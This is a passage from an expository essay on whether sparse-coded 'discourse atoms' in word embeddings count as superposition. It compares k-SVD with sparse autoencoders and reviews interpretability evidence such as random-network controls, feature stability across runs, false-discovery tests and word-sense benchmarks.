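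The vocabulary has tens of thousands of sense vectors, more than the embedding has dimensions, but the same is true of the word vectors. Some researchers do count every token as a feature. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, describe an analysis that does so to study how a language model's errors fall as its width increases. By that standard, any embedding with more words than dimensions already has superposition, and the discovery that some words are sums of senses is no further evidence of it.

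The atoms are therefore the better match. There are 6.7 atoms per dimension, and each word uses at most five. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring superposition by the number of effective features per neuron, which is lower when a few features account for most of the activity. The equivalent figure for word vectors would be 6.7 if the vocabulary used all 2,000 atoms equally. Uneven use would lower it, but the atoms would still interfere unless it fell below 1.

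### Is there room for 2,000 atoms?

Any number of directions can be drawn in 300 dimensions, so counting them isn't enough. Shi and colleagues use a definition with two conditions: the features' directions must overlap, and a single decoder must be able to recover each feature's value to within a chosen tolerance. (A decoder is any procedure that works back from the vector to the features.)

The second condition belongs to compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering a long list of numbers from a few measurements when most of the numbers are zero. To recover k nonzero numbers out of m, the required number of measurements grows in proportion to

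k · ln(m/k).

With five atoms out of 2,000, the formula gives 5 × ln(400), or about 30. Word vectors have 300 dimensions, ten times as many. The formula leaves out a constant factor, but the atoms would meet the requirement unless that factor were above ten.

Passing the test shows only that 2,000 atoms could fit. Even with a factor of four, the formula would allow about 16 million atoms in the same space, so passing is no evidence that there are 2,000 rather than 200 or 200,000.

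The guarantee also depends on how the directions are arranged. Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026) state in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* that the compression must roughly preserve the distances between sparse combinations of features. Random directions meet this requirement with high probability, but discourse atoms aren't random. Atoms for related topics, such as jazz and rock, lie close together, so a decoder could easily confuse them. The standard guarantee also assumes that the decoder knows the directions in advance, whereas k-SVD has to learn them from the word vectors.

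A simpler decoder needs more dimensions to identify the same number of active features. Ivanitskiy and colleagues analysed one that takes the inner product of the vector with each feature's direction, subtracts a threshold and applies a ReLU. In their model, each feature is either absent or present at full strength. With d dimensions and n random directions, the decoder identifies every set of up to about √(d/ln n) active features. If the directions are well spread out, it identifies nearly all sets of up to about d/ln n. For 300 dimensions and 2,000 atoms, these limits are about 6 and 39. Five atoms per word is below both, but the theorems give only orders of magnitude, so the gap between five and six is too small to rely on.

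The assumption of equal strengths matters for rare senses. Suppose a word's vector is the sum of five random atoms, each with a coefficient of 1. Its inner products with those five will be close to 1, and its largest inner product with any of the other 1,995 atoms will be about 0.44, so a threshold of 0.65 separates the two groups. Now suppose the word has two senses, one nine times as common as the other, with the 2018 weights. As in the earlier comparison with 2,000 random directions, dozens of unrelated atoms would match the vector at least as well as the rare sense's atom, so no threshold could separate that atom from all the unrelated ones.

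### Alternatives and things present together

Several features can be active at once, but a word usually has only one of its senses in a given use. A text can be in French and mention a dog, whereas "tie" in a match report doesn't also mean a garment. Elhage and colleagues point out that a network that only has to represent one item at a time can tolerate an extreme degree of superposition. If a vector held only the sense in use, the senses of "tie" would never interfere with one another.

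The best reason to treat this difference as minor is that the vector represents the word rather than one use of it. "Tie" can refer to clothing or to a drawn match, and its vector has to represent both facts at once, so decoding it is the same task as decoding two active features. Topics can also occur together in running text. Arora and colleagues report that the discourse at a typical place in a text seems to combine three or four atoms, as one might expect in an article about a football club's finances. They left the consequences of this for future work.

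The difference affects what a person can conclude from finding an atom, though it hardly affects whether the atoms fit into the space. The clothing atom in the vector for "tie" shows that the word can mean an item of clothing, whereas a clothing feature in a network's activations is supposed to show that this particular input is about clothing.

### Frequency and strength

In an activation vector, a feature's coefficient represents how strongly the current input has that feature. In a word embedding, under both the 2016 and the 2018 formulas, a sense's coefficient depends on how often the word has that sense in the whole text collection. The coefficient for the clothing sense of "tie" is therefore the same in a wedding report as in a football report.

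One could answer that frequency is a kind of strength, since a word that refers to clothing nine times out of ten is more of a clothing word than one that does so once in ten. Arora and colleagues also had a way to recalculate the weights for each sentence using Bayes' rule, so that the weights depend on the input.

But the recalculated weights are probabilities. In the earlier wedding sentence, "tie" had a 69% chance of meaning clothing and a 31% chance of meaning a football result. These percentages measure uncertainty about which meaning is right, whereas the same numbers as feature strengths would mean that the sentence was about both. This difference is harder to dismiss, because someone who read the weights as strengths would misunderstand the sentence.

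### Stored vectors and activations

A word embedding is a table of stored parameters, whereas a network computes its activations afresh for every input.

This is probably the least important difference, because each token's stored vector becomes part of the activations that enter a language model's first layer. Elhage and colleagues state that superposition can occur in a word embedding. But someone could in principle inspect every vector in an embedding, whereas a language model produces different activations for a practically unlimited number of contexts.

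### Filtering out interference

In the toy models, superposition appeared only when the network had a nonlinear step to remove interference. Shi and colleagues explain why with two features that share one dimension. Suppose each feature is present in 1% of inputs, independently of the other, and the network stores the first minus the second as a single number. A positive number means the first feature is present, and a negative number means the second is. Applying a ReLU to the number recovers the first feature, and applying one to its negative recovers the second, unless both features occur together, which happens in one input out of 10,000. This decoder accounts for about 99% of the variance in each feature. The best linear decoder accounts for only half, however rare the features are.

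Arora and colleagues didn't show that anything in the training of word vectors filters interference in this way. The exponential in their model of text is the best candidate, because it makes strong matches count for far more than weak ones. Sparse coding is also nonlinear, because it keeps at most five atoms and discards the rest.

Neither the exponential nor sparse coding does everything the ReLU does in the toy models. The exponential is part of an assumption about how people produce text, and it reduces the relative effect of weak matches without removing them. Researchers run sparse coding after training has finished, whereas adding the ReLU to the toy models changed which features the network learned to store.

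### Does anything use the atoms?

Word2vec, GloVe and SN have no later layers that could read an atom from a word's vector and act on it. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on a scale with six levels:

1. A vector contains some information about the feature.
2. A decoder can recover the feature's value accurately.
3. Researchers have identified the feature's actual direction.
4. Replacing the vector with its reconstruction from features preserves what the model does.
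5. Changing the feature changes the model's behaviour through the expected pathway.
6. The explanation predicts results that it wasn't fitted to.

The experiments on word senses are relevant to the first three levels at most. A feature can be readable without being useful. For example, Shi and colleagues cite a result by Kaarel Hänni and colleagues that some networks with random weights make "A and B" readable for every pair of inputs A and B, even though these networks were never trained to compute it.

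One argument for counting the atoms as features in superposition is that Elhage and colleagues define superposition by the numbers of features and dimensions, and don't require the network to use the features. Li and Jurafsky also suggested that programs that take word vectors as input extract the sense information they need. One could test this by subtracting the clothing atom from the vector for "tie" and checking whether such a program stops treating the word as clothing. Until someone does, the atoms might describe the vectors well even though no program relies on them.

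### Polysemous words and polysemantic neurons

The terms "polysemous" and "polysemantic" are easy to mix up. A polysemous word is an input with several meanings, while a polysemantic neuron is a unit inside a network that responds to several unrelated kinds of input. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* mentions neurons in vision models that respond to both poetry and dice.

Elhage and colleagues usually reserve the term "neuron" for axes that the network makes special, for example by applying an activation function to each number separately. Word vectors have no such axes. A rotated set of word vectors fits the text equally well, so it makes no sense to ask what the 17th entry responds to. Discourse atoms are directions, and if the word vectors were rotated, k-SVD would find the same atoms, rotated the same way, provided it started from the same words.

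A polysemantic neuron also doesn't prove that a network has superposition. If two features each align with one neuron and we rotate both features by 45 degrees, both neurons respond to both features, but the features' directions remain perpendicular. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* also suggests that a network may use one neuron for two features that usually occur together, or that a calculation may need to mix features. For example, a network can compute x times y from the squares of x + y and x − y, which requires neurons that respond to both numbers. Bereska and colleagues add that polysemantic neurons can arise by accident during training, or because noise leads a network to store information redundantly.

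An even simpler explanation for a neuron that responds to both senses of "bank" could be that it responds to the word itself. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, tested this on nine language models with 110 million to 70 billion parameters. Using 407 ambiguous words from SemCor, they compared the neurons' activations for pairs of sentences that used the same word with different meanings and pairs that used different words with the same meaning.

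In all nine models, sharing a word produced more similar activations than sharing a meaning. For the largest model, the average cosine similarity was 0.117 for a shared word and 0.076 for a shared meaning. Among neurons that standard methods had flagged as polysemantic, about 57% of the pairs of inputs that activated the same neuron also shared a word. Ait Hou and Hwa caution that 57% isn't a general rate, because they chose ambiguous words on purpose. When they corrected the standard score for GPT-2, the label changed for 6.5% to 10.4% of the flagged neurons, which they consider a conservative estimate.

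The effect weakened in later layers. Ait Hou and Hwa calculated how much more overlap came from a shared word than from a shared meaning, as a fraction of the full range of overlap. In GPT-2 this fell from 0.74 to 0.29 with depth. For the models' fixed token vectors, before any processing, it was between 0.71 and 0.88. They conclude that the effect isn't merely inherited from the token vectors. By their own criterion, the later figures should then be higher than those for the token vectors, but in GPT-2 most are lower. It seems more natural to suppose that the network starts with one vector per spelling and gradually separates the meanings. In that case, much of the overlap comes from the same merging of senses that Arora and colleagues studied, and it would occur even if the network had more dimensions than it needed.

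Ait Hou and Hwa also ran the kind of intervention that is missing for discourse atoms. They looked for neurons in GPT-2 that responded differently to two senses of a word, A and B, and disabled them by replacing their activations with average values. Disabling the neurons for sense B raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, by 2.62 on sentences with sense B and by only 0.10 on sentences with sense A. Disabling the neurons for sense A raised it by only 0.55 on sentences with sense A. Disabling random neurons changed perplexity by up to 0.64, so only the neurons for sense B had a clearly larger effect than random ones.

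### How recent work cites the result

Researchers still use "superposition" in both ways. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) describes it as the idea that representations of separate concepts add up to represent their combined meaning. This definition doesn't require more concepts than dimensions, and it is close to what Arora and colleagues meant. But its concepts are all aspects of one input, so word senses that exclude each other don't fit it neatly.

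More often, recent papers define superposition as representing more features than there are dimensions, and cite the word-sense result as its origin. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) traces the "modern notion of superposition" to Arora and Goh's work on embeddings, and credits the toy models with showing that superposition occurs in at least some situations. This credits both lines of work fairly, but it doesn't distinguish the discourse atoms from the sum of word senses.

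Shi and colleagues are more careful in their survey, which discusses the result under classical sparse coding, as an early application to a model's internal representations, and specifies that it concerns raw word vectors. They credit the later work on toy models with developing the questions about interference, about when sharing dimensions is worthwhile, and about the drawbacks of computing with overlapping features.

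Other papers don't keep these distinctions clear. Ivanitskiy and colleagues cite "tie" as an example of superposition "in the wild", next to sparse autoencoders applied to language models. They correctly describe the word as a combination of discourse atoms, which is the part that fits their definition. But their theory is about neurons' activations for one input, and they don't mention that the atoms of "tie" come from different uses of the word. Liu and colleagues cite the word-sense paper for the claim that individual neurons respond to several independent features, although that paper has no results about neurons.

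Some histories of superposition leave out the word-sense result. *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws* (2026) traces the superposition hypothesis to work on polysemantic neurons in 2020. Bereska and colleagues go straight from analogies between word vectors, such as "king" minus "man" plus "woman", to the toy models. Elhage and colleagues describe research on word senses and research on polysemantic neurons as parallel lines of work, so a history that starts with neurons is incomplete but not wrong.

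Researchers have not settled whether large language models have feature superposition. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls superposition "a hypothesis, not an established fact", and warns that dictionary learning can find interpretable features even where there is no superposition. The same warning applies to word vectors. An atom whose nearest words are "trousers", "blouse" and "waistcoat" is easy to interpret, but that alone doesn't show the vectors were built from 2,000 such directions.

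## Does finding readable atoms prove that they are really there?

People can name most of the 2,000 or so discourse atoms by reading the nearest words, but this does not prove that training built the word vectors from those directions. Readable directions are easy to find in word vectors, so being able to name one shows little more than that similar words have similar vectors.

### Why readable atoms come cheaply

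k-SVD starts from randomly chosen word vectors, and one of these might be the vector for "trousers". Its nearest neighbours would probably be words like "blouse", "waistcoat" and "skirt", which any reader would call a clothing topic. Many atoms would therefore be readable before any sparse coding had been done. A fair test would mix the finished atoms with these starting ones and check whether people found the finished ones easier to name. Arora and colleagues report no such comparison.

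Clusters also produce readable directions. If word vectors formed tight groups by subject and none were a sum of sense vectors, the centre of each group would still have related words around it.

The researcher's choice of m and k also affects the result. Suppose the vectors for temperature words lie along an arc from "freezing" through "lukewarm" to "scorching". With two atoms for the arc, k-SVD might find a cold one and a hot one and combine them to represent "lukewarm". With four, it might find cold, cool, warm and hot. People could name every atom in both sets, although the arc has no natural number of parts. Arora and colleagues also discarded atoms whose nearest words weren't close to one another, which partly explains why the remaining atoms are readable.

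The answer also depends on what "really there" means. Clothing could be a real topic in Wikipedia without being one of the directions that word vectors are sums of. It could also be one of those directions without any program using it.

### From k-SVD to sparse autoencoders

Most research on this problem concerns language models, but the method came from older fields. In 1996, Bruno Olshausen and David Field showed that sparse coding could explain which visual patterns make simple cells in the mammalian visual cortex respond. In 2021, Yun, Chen, Olshausen and LeCun applied dictionary learning to transformers, the type of network that includes BERT. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) recount in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* that Yun and colleagues interpreted each direction by hand, from the tokens that activated it most.

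In December 2022, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge proposed using sparse autoencoders to separate features in superposition. Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues applied them to language models in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), and Trenton Bricken and colleagues published similar work that year. In *FaithfulSAE* (2025), Cho, Oh and colleagues credit the architecture to Faruqui and colleagues' 2015 sparse word vectors, but Heap and colleagues cite examples from as early as 2006.

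For an activation vector h, a sparse autoencoder computes

z = σ(E · h + b)

ĥ = D · z + b′

where the columns of the matrix D play the role of atoms and the numbers in z are their coefficients. The function σ sets most of the coefficients to zero. In the TopK version, it keeps only the k largest, much as k-SVD allows each word at most k atoms. Training adjusts both matrices and the offsets b and b′ to make ĥ close to h, and some versions add a penalty for large coefficients.

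The main computational change is the encoder E, which applies one learned rule to every vector, whereas k-SVD runs a separate search for each. The rule is fast enough for billions of vectors, but E cannot correct its first estimate.

A language model also provides more data, because it computes a new vector for every occurrence of a word. Arora and colleagues had about 60,000 word vectors, or 30 per atom. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders with 16,384 features on a billion GPT-2 activations, or about 61,000 per feature. Having so much more data for each direction might make sparse autoencoders more reliable than k-SVD at identifying the true features.

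### Tests with known features

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues checked this with artificial data. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and built each data vector from about 20 of them. They trained four kinds of sparse autoencoder, giving each the correct number of features and the correct average number of active features.

When all features were equally common, three of the four autoencoder designs explained about 67% of the variance in the data but found almost none of the 3,200 true directions. One of the three, BatchTopK, had a close match (a cosine above 0.8) for only 3 of them. The fourth design, TopK, found 99.9%. So an autoencoder can reconstruct data fairly well from the wrong directions, and two designs built for similar purposes can differ greatly in how many of the right ones they find.

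In a second test, the features' frequencies ranged from about one input in 16 to one in 316,000. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK found 43% of the features and the others found only 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most frequent.

This is a harder problem than the one k-SVD faces with word vectors. For 20 active features out of 3,200, the compressed sensing formula gives about 20 × ln(160), or 101 dimensions, times an unknown constant, and the artificial vectors had 100. Word vectors have ten times as many dimensions as the formula gives for five atoms out of 2,000, before the constant. TopK, the most successful autoencoder design, is also the most similar to k-SVD, because both set a hard limit on how many components each vector can use. The second test is more worrying. Finding an atom that only a few words need does little to reduce the total error, so k-SVD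 may miss it for the same reason that the autoencoders could miss rare features.

In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied theoretically when a sparse autoencoder recovers the true features. In one example, three features lie in a plane at 120 degrees to one another, with strengths of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The optimal encoder in their theory recovers 0.3 of the first feature and nothing of the other two. A search that kept adjusting the coefficients could do better, because 0.4 of the first feature and 0.2 of the second add up to the same point as the original mixture. Even that search would miss the third feature, since equal amounts of all three cancel out.

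Cui and colleagues prove that the solution is unique and recovers every feature when almost every input has at most one feature and no two features point in similar directions. Discourse atoms meet neither condition, because a word can have five of them and the atoms for jazz and rock lie close together. The proof also assumes that true features exist, so it can't show that a given set of vectors has any.

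### Random networks and random directions

Another test of the inference is to apply the method where there should be nothing to find. Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each size, they used the trained model and several versions with random parameters, including the model before training.

To score readability, a large language model wrote an explanation of each feature from examples of text that activated it. The model was then given passages with certain words marked and judged whether the marks fitted the explanation. For the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained network and the random ones overlapped. Scores fell to about chance only in a control where each occurrence of a word received a new random starting vector.

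A random network can produce readable features because it still treats each token consistently. If "tie" always enters as the same vector, some feature will respond to "tie" and little else, and "the word 'tie'" will accurately explain that feature. Heap and colleagues found support for this by counting how many different tokens activated each feature. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, but in random models they still responded to only one or a few.

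They leave open whether sparse autoencoders find something real in trained models, and conclude only that high average readability scores don't show that they do. The scores also differed more between trained and random networks when the models were small. Bricken and colleagues had earlier found a clear difference between trained and random one-layer transformers.

The random-network result doesn't transfer directly to discourse atoms. If the word vectors were random, the words nearest to an atom would have nothing in common, so the atoms would be unreadable. Arora and colleagues' readable atoms must therefore reflect something in the training text. This control doesn't show whether that something is a set of 2,000 topics or only similarity between words.

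In their one comparison on word vectors, Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on 300-dimensional GloVe vectors and on random Gaussian vectors with the same mean and variance, then measured how sparse the codes could be at each level of accuracy. The gap between GloVe and the random vectors was smaller than the gap they had found for artificial data made from known sparse features. By this measure, GloVe vectors look less like sparse sums than the artificial data do. The evidence is slight, because it comes from a single run and the artificial features may have been sparser than real topics. But passing the GloVe vectors through a small random network made them easier to code sparsely, although a random network can't add information about words. An accurate sparse code is therefore poor evidence that the vectors were sparse sums to begin with.

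Korznikov and colleagues used a different baseline, leaving the language model unchanged and restricting what the autoencoder could learn. In one version, the feature directions stayed at their random starting values throughout training. In another, they could change but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with those values. A third version froze the encoder instead. On activations from Google's Gemma-2-2B, the baselines scored 0.87 for readability and explained 79% of the variance, compared with 0.90 and 85% for fully trained autoencoders.

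The version with a cosine of 0.8 is less random than it sounds. A direction that keeps that cosine with its starting point can still reach a cosine of 0.6 with a feature perpendicular to the starting point, whereas two random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of these activations typically have a cosine of about 0.02. This version could therefore have learned a good deal about the true features, but the same argument doesn't apply to the version whose directions never moved.

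### Do the same features come back?

If features belong to the data, an autoencoder trained from a different random start should find them again. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 autoencoders on the same GPT-2 activations, in the same order, changing only the starting values. They counted a feature as found again if another run had a feature whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7.

About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. More training helped only up to a point, and about 8% of features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens. The unstable share rose from 5% to 12% as the researchers raised the number of active features from 32 to 80. An older design that used a penalty instead of a fixed limit on active features had almost no unstable features, but its reconstructions were less accurate.

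Stability clearly separated trained networks from random ones, while readability did not. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the share of stable features fell sharply in a randomly initialised GPT-2, although many features' explanations still scored highly.

Features that don't reappear in another run may still reflect real structure. Together, the unstable features of one run covered much the same region of the activation space as those of another. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data in 32 dimensions, where 80 true features pointed in general directions and 20 lay in a single plane. The autoencoders found the 80 almost perfectly in every run. They also found the plane but divided it up differently each time, so a direction from one run reappeared in another only about a quarter of the time. Many sets of directions can describe the same plane, and the reconstruction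 error can't be used to identify the true one. Closely related topics, such as styles of music, could pose the same problem for discourse atoms.

Stability also varies greatly between models. Cho and colleagues used text from the Pile, a large public collection, to train pairs of autoencoders that differed only in their random start. The autoencoders in a pair shared 54% of their features for GPT-2, but only 22% for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and 11% for one with 8 billion. Training settings differed between models, so size may not be the only cause.

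Cho and colleagues suspected that the text used to train the autoencoders caused the instability, since a model may behave erratically on text unlike its own training data. They therefore trained autoencoders on text the model had generated. For Pythia 2.8B, this raised the proportion of shared features to 29%, compared with 13% to 22% for three collections of instructions. But for models such as GPT-2 and Llama, ordinary web text usually gave slightly more stable features than the models' own text. Unsuitable text may therefore explain some of the instability, but not most of it.

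Finding the same atoms on repeated runs doesn't prove that word vectors are sums of them. k-means finds the same centres on every run if the clusters are well separated, whether or not any vector is a sum of those centres. Two-thirds of Arora and colleagues' atoms recurred in other runs, which rules out the random start as their source, but they may still only reflect clusters in the word vectors.

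### How many features are false discoveries?

Anyone who searches thousands of features for one that matches a concept will find some matches by luck. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) adapts a statistical method called knockoffs to this problem. For each feature, a program generates a decoy that has the same correlations with the other features but no connection of its own to the concept. It then trains a classifier on the real features and decoys together and keeps only the features that the classifier relies on clearly more than on their decoys. The number of decoys that the classifier relies on more than on their originals gives an estimate of how many features were kept by luck.

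Enkhbayar applied this to the 512 most active features of an autoencoder for the smallest Pythia model, using 4,096 sentences from film reviews labelled as positive or negative. The method kept 129 features, with a target of at most 10% false discoveries, or about 13 features. He describes the other three-quarters as noise or spurious correlations, which goes too far, because a real feature that responds to French text would fail a test about sentiment. The guarantee also depends on modelling the features' distribution well. He used a Gaussian, although sparse features are zero most of the time.

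The idea would be easy to apply to discourse atoms. One could add 2,000 random decoy directions to the 2,000 atoms, run the search for each word's five atoms, and count how many of the selected directions were decoys. If the fourth and fifth selections were often decoys, there would be less reason to trust the atoms at the end of each word's list.

The police lineup test already does something similar for senses, using the senses of other words as decoys. About a third of the program's answers were decoys, partly because it had to give four answers even for words with fewer senses.

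### What happens when someone removes a feature?

The best way to answer these doubts would be to change a feature and get the effect its name predicts. Gerasimov and colleagues took a step in this direction. They replaced GPT-2's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, left out some of the features, and measured how well the model predicted the next token. Leaving out stable features harmed prediction much more than leaving out four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features were active less than half as often, but there were so many more of them that they had more activations in total.

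So the stable features carry information that GPT-2's predictions depend on. But removing any direction that accounts for much of the variation in the activations should make predictions worse, whatever its label. A more specific test would remove a clothing feature and check that predictions got worse for text about clothes and hardly changed for other text. Ait Hou and Hwa tried this kind of test with neurons for word senses, and it worked for only one of the two senses.

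Korznikov and colleagues' tests included RAVEL, which measures whether changing selected features alters one fact in a model's representation without disturbing others. Fully trained autoencoders scored 0.72, and the partly random baselines scored 0.73. An edit can therefore work as intended even when the autoencoder has learned little about the model's own directions. A language model's later layers respond to any change in the activations, including changes along directions the model doesn't normally use to represent the fact being edited.

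Edits can still be useful in practice. Shi and colleagues find that recovered features help with detection and intervention in particular settings. Someone who only wants to change a model's output may not care whether the direction they use is one of the model's own features. But the argument for discourse atoms does depend on whether the atoms are really there, because it is about what the vectors are made of.

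### Do different senses activate different features?

Testing sparse autoencoders on ambiguous words comes close to Arora and colleagues' original question. In *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) collected 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a word. The word has the same meaning in both sentences in half of the pairs and different meanings in the rest, as with "space" in a sentence about astronauts and in one about the gap between someone's teeth. For each pair, they checked whether the word activated the same feature most strongly in both sentences.

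Some individual results look convincing. Minegishi and colleagues calculated which output words each feature would make GPT-2 more likely to produce. These included "flight", "shuttle" and "gravity" for the astronaut sentence, and "occupied", "vacated" and "Layout" for the teeth sentence.

The overall results are much weaker. These are the figures for three publicly available autoencoders:

| Language model | Different feature when meanings differ | Different feature when meanings match | Accuracy |
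|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 38% | 6% | 66% |
| Pythia 70M | 32% | 28% | 51% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 30% | 26% | 52% |

Guessing would be 50% accurate. The GPT-2 autoencoder does respond to meaning, but in 62% of the pairs with different meanings, the same feature still came first. For the other two models, a change of meaning made almost no difference. Larger autoencoders helped only a little. In Minegishi and colleagues' own tests on the fourth layer of GPT-2, accuracy rose from 60% with 8 features per dimension to 67% with 64, and then stopped rising.

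Minegishi and colleagues conclude that deeper layers separate meanings better, because different meanings more often activated different features from about the sixth of GPT-2's twelve layers onward. They found the same when they trained autoencoders on the output of the attention mechanism, the part of each layer that brings in information from other words. This measure is hard to interpret alone because, as they point out, features chosen at random would differ for almost every pair, whatever the meanings were. Overall accuracy was lower in the sixth layer than in the fourth for four of the five autoencoder sizes, and attention outputs did worse when the measure also counted pairs with matching meanings. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore come from features changing more readily whether or not the meaning does.

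The test could also underestimate sparse autoencoders, because it considers only the strongest feature. If that feature represents the word "space" itself, it should be the same in both sentences, and the second or third strongest feature could represent the meaning. This would fit Ait Hou and Hwa's finding that sharing a word affects GPT-2's neurons more than sharing a meaning. Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge the limitation and suggest comparing all the active features.

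### Which of these checks did the discourse atoms pass?

The atoms did best on the test in which Arora and colleagues restarted the algorithm and looked for matching atoms, even though their standard for a match was stricter than the one Gerasimov and colleagues used. This kind of test is better evidence than readability that the atoms are really there, because features from a GPT-2 with random weights fail it.

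They did worst on false discoveries, such as the opera singers in the list for "tie", and they also missed real senses, especially of verbs.

Arora and colleagues completed only half of the test with known answers, because they don't report whether k-SVD can find the two parts of a pseudoword's vector. They also don't report comparing the finished atoms with the starting ones, or with atoms from artificial vectors that have similar clusters but aren't built as sums. They didn't test the effect of removing an atom.

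The missing half of the pseudoword test would be the easiest to add. After merging 1,000 pairs of words, one could run k-SVD and compare each pseudoword's five atoms with the ten or so atoms of its two original words. Five atoms chosen at random from 2,000 would almost never match any of the ten, so even two or three matches would be strong evidence that sparse coding recovers the parts of a sum. Repeating the test with pairs of increasingly unequal frequency would show how rare a sense can become before its atoms disappear from the pseudoword's five, a threshold for which the 2016 and 2018 formulas give very different predictions.
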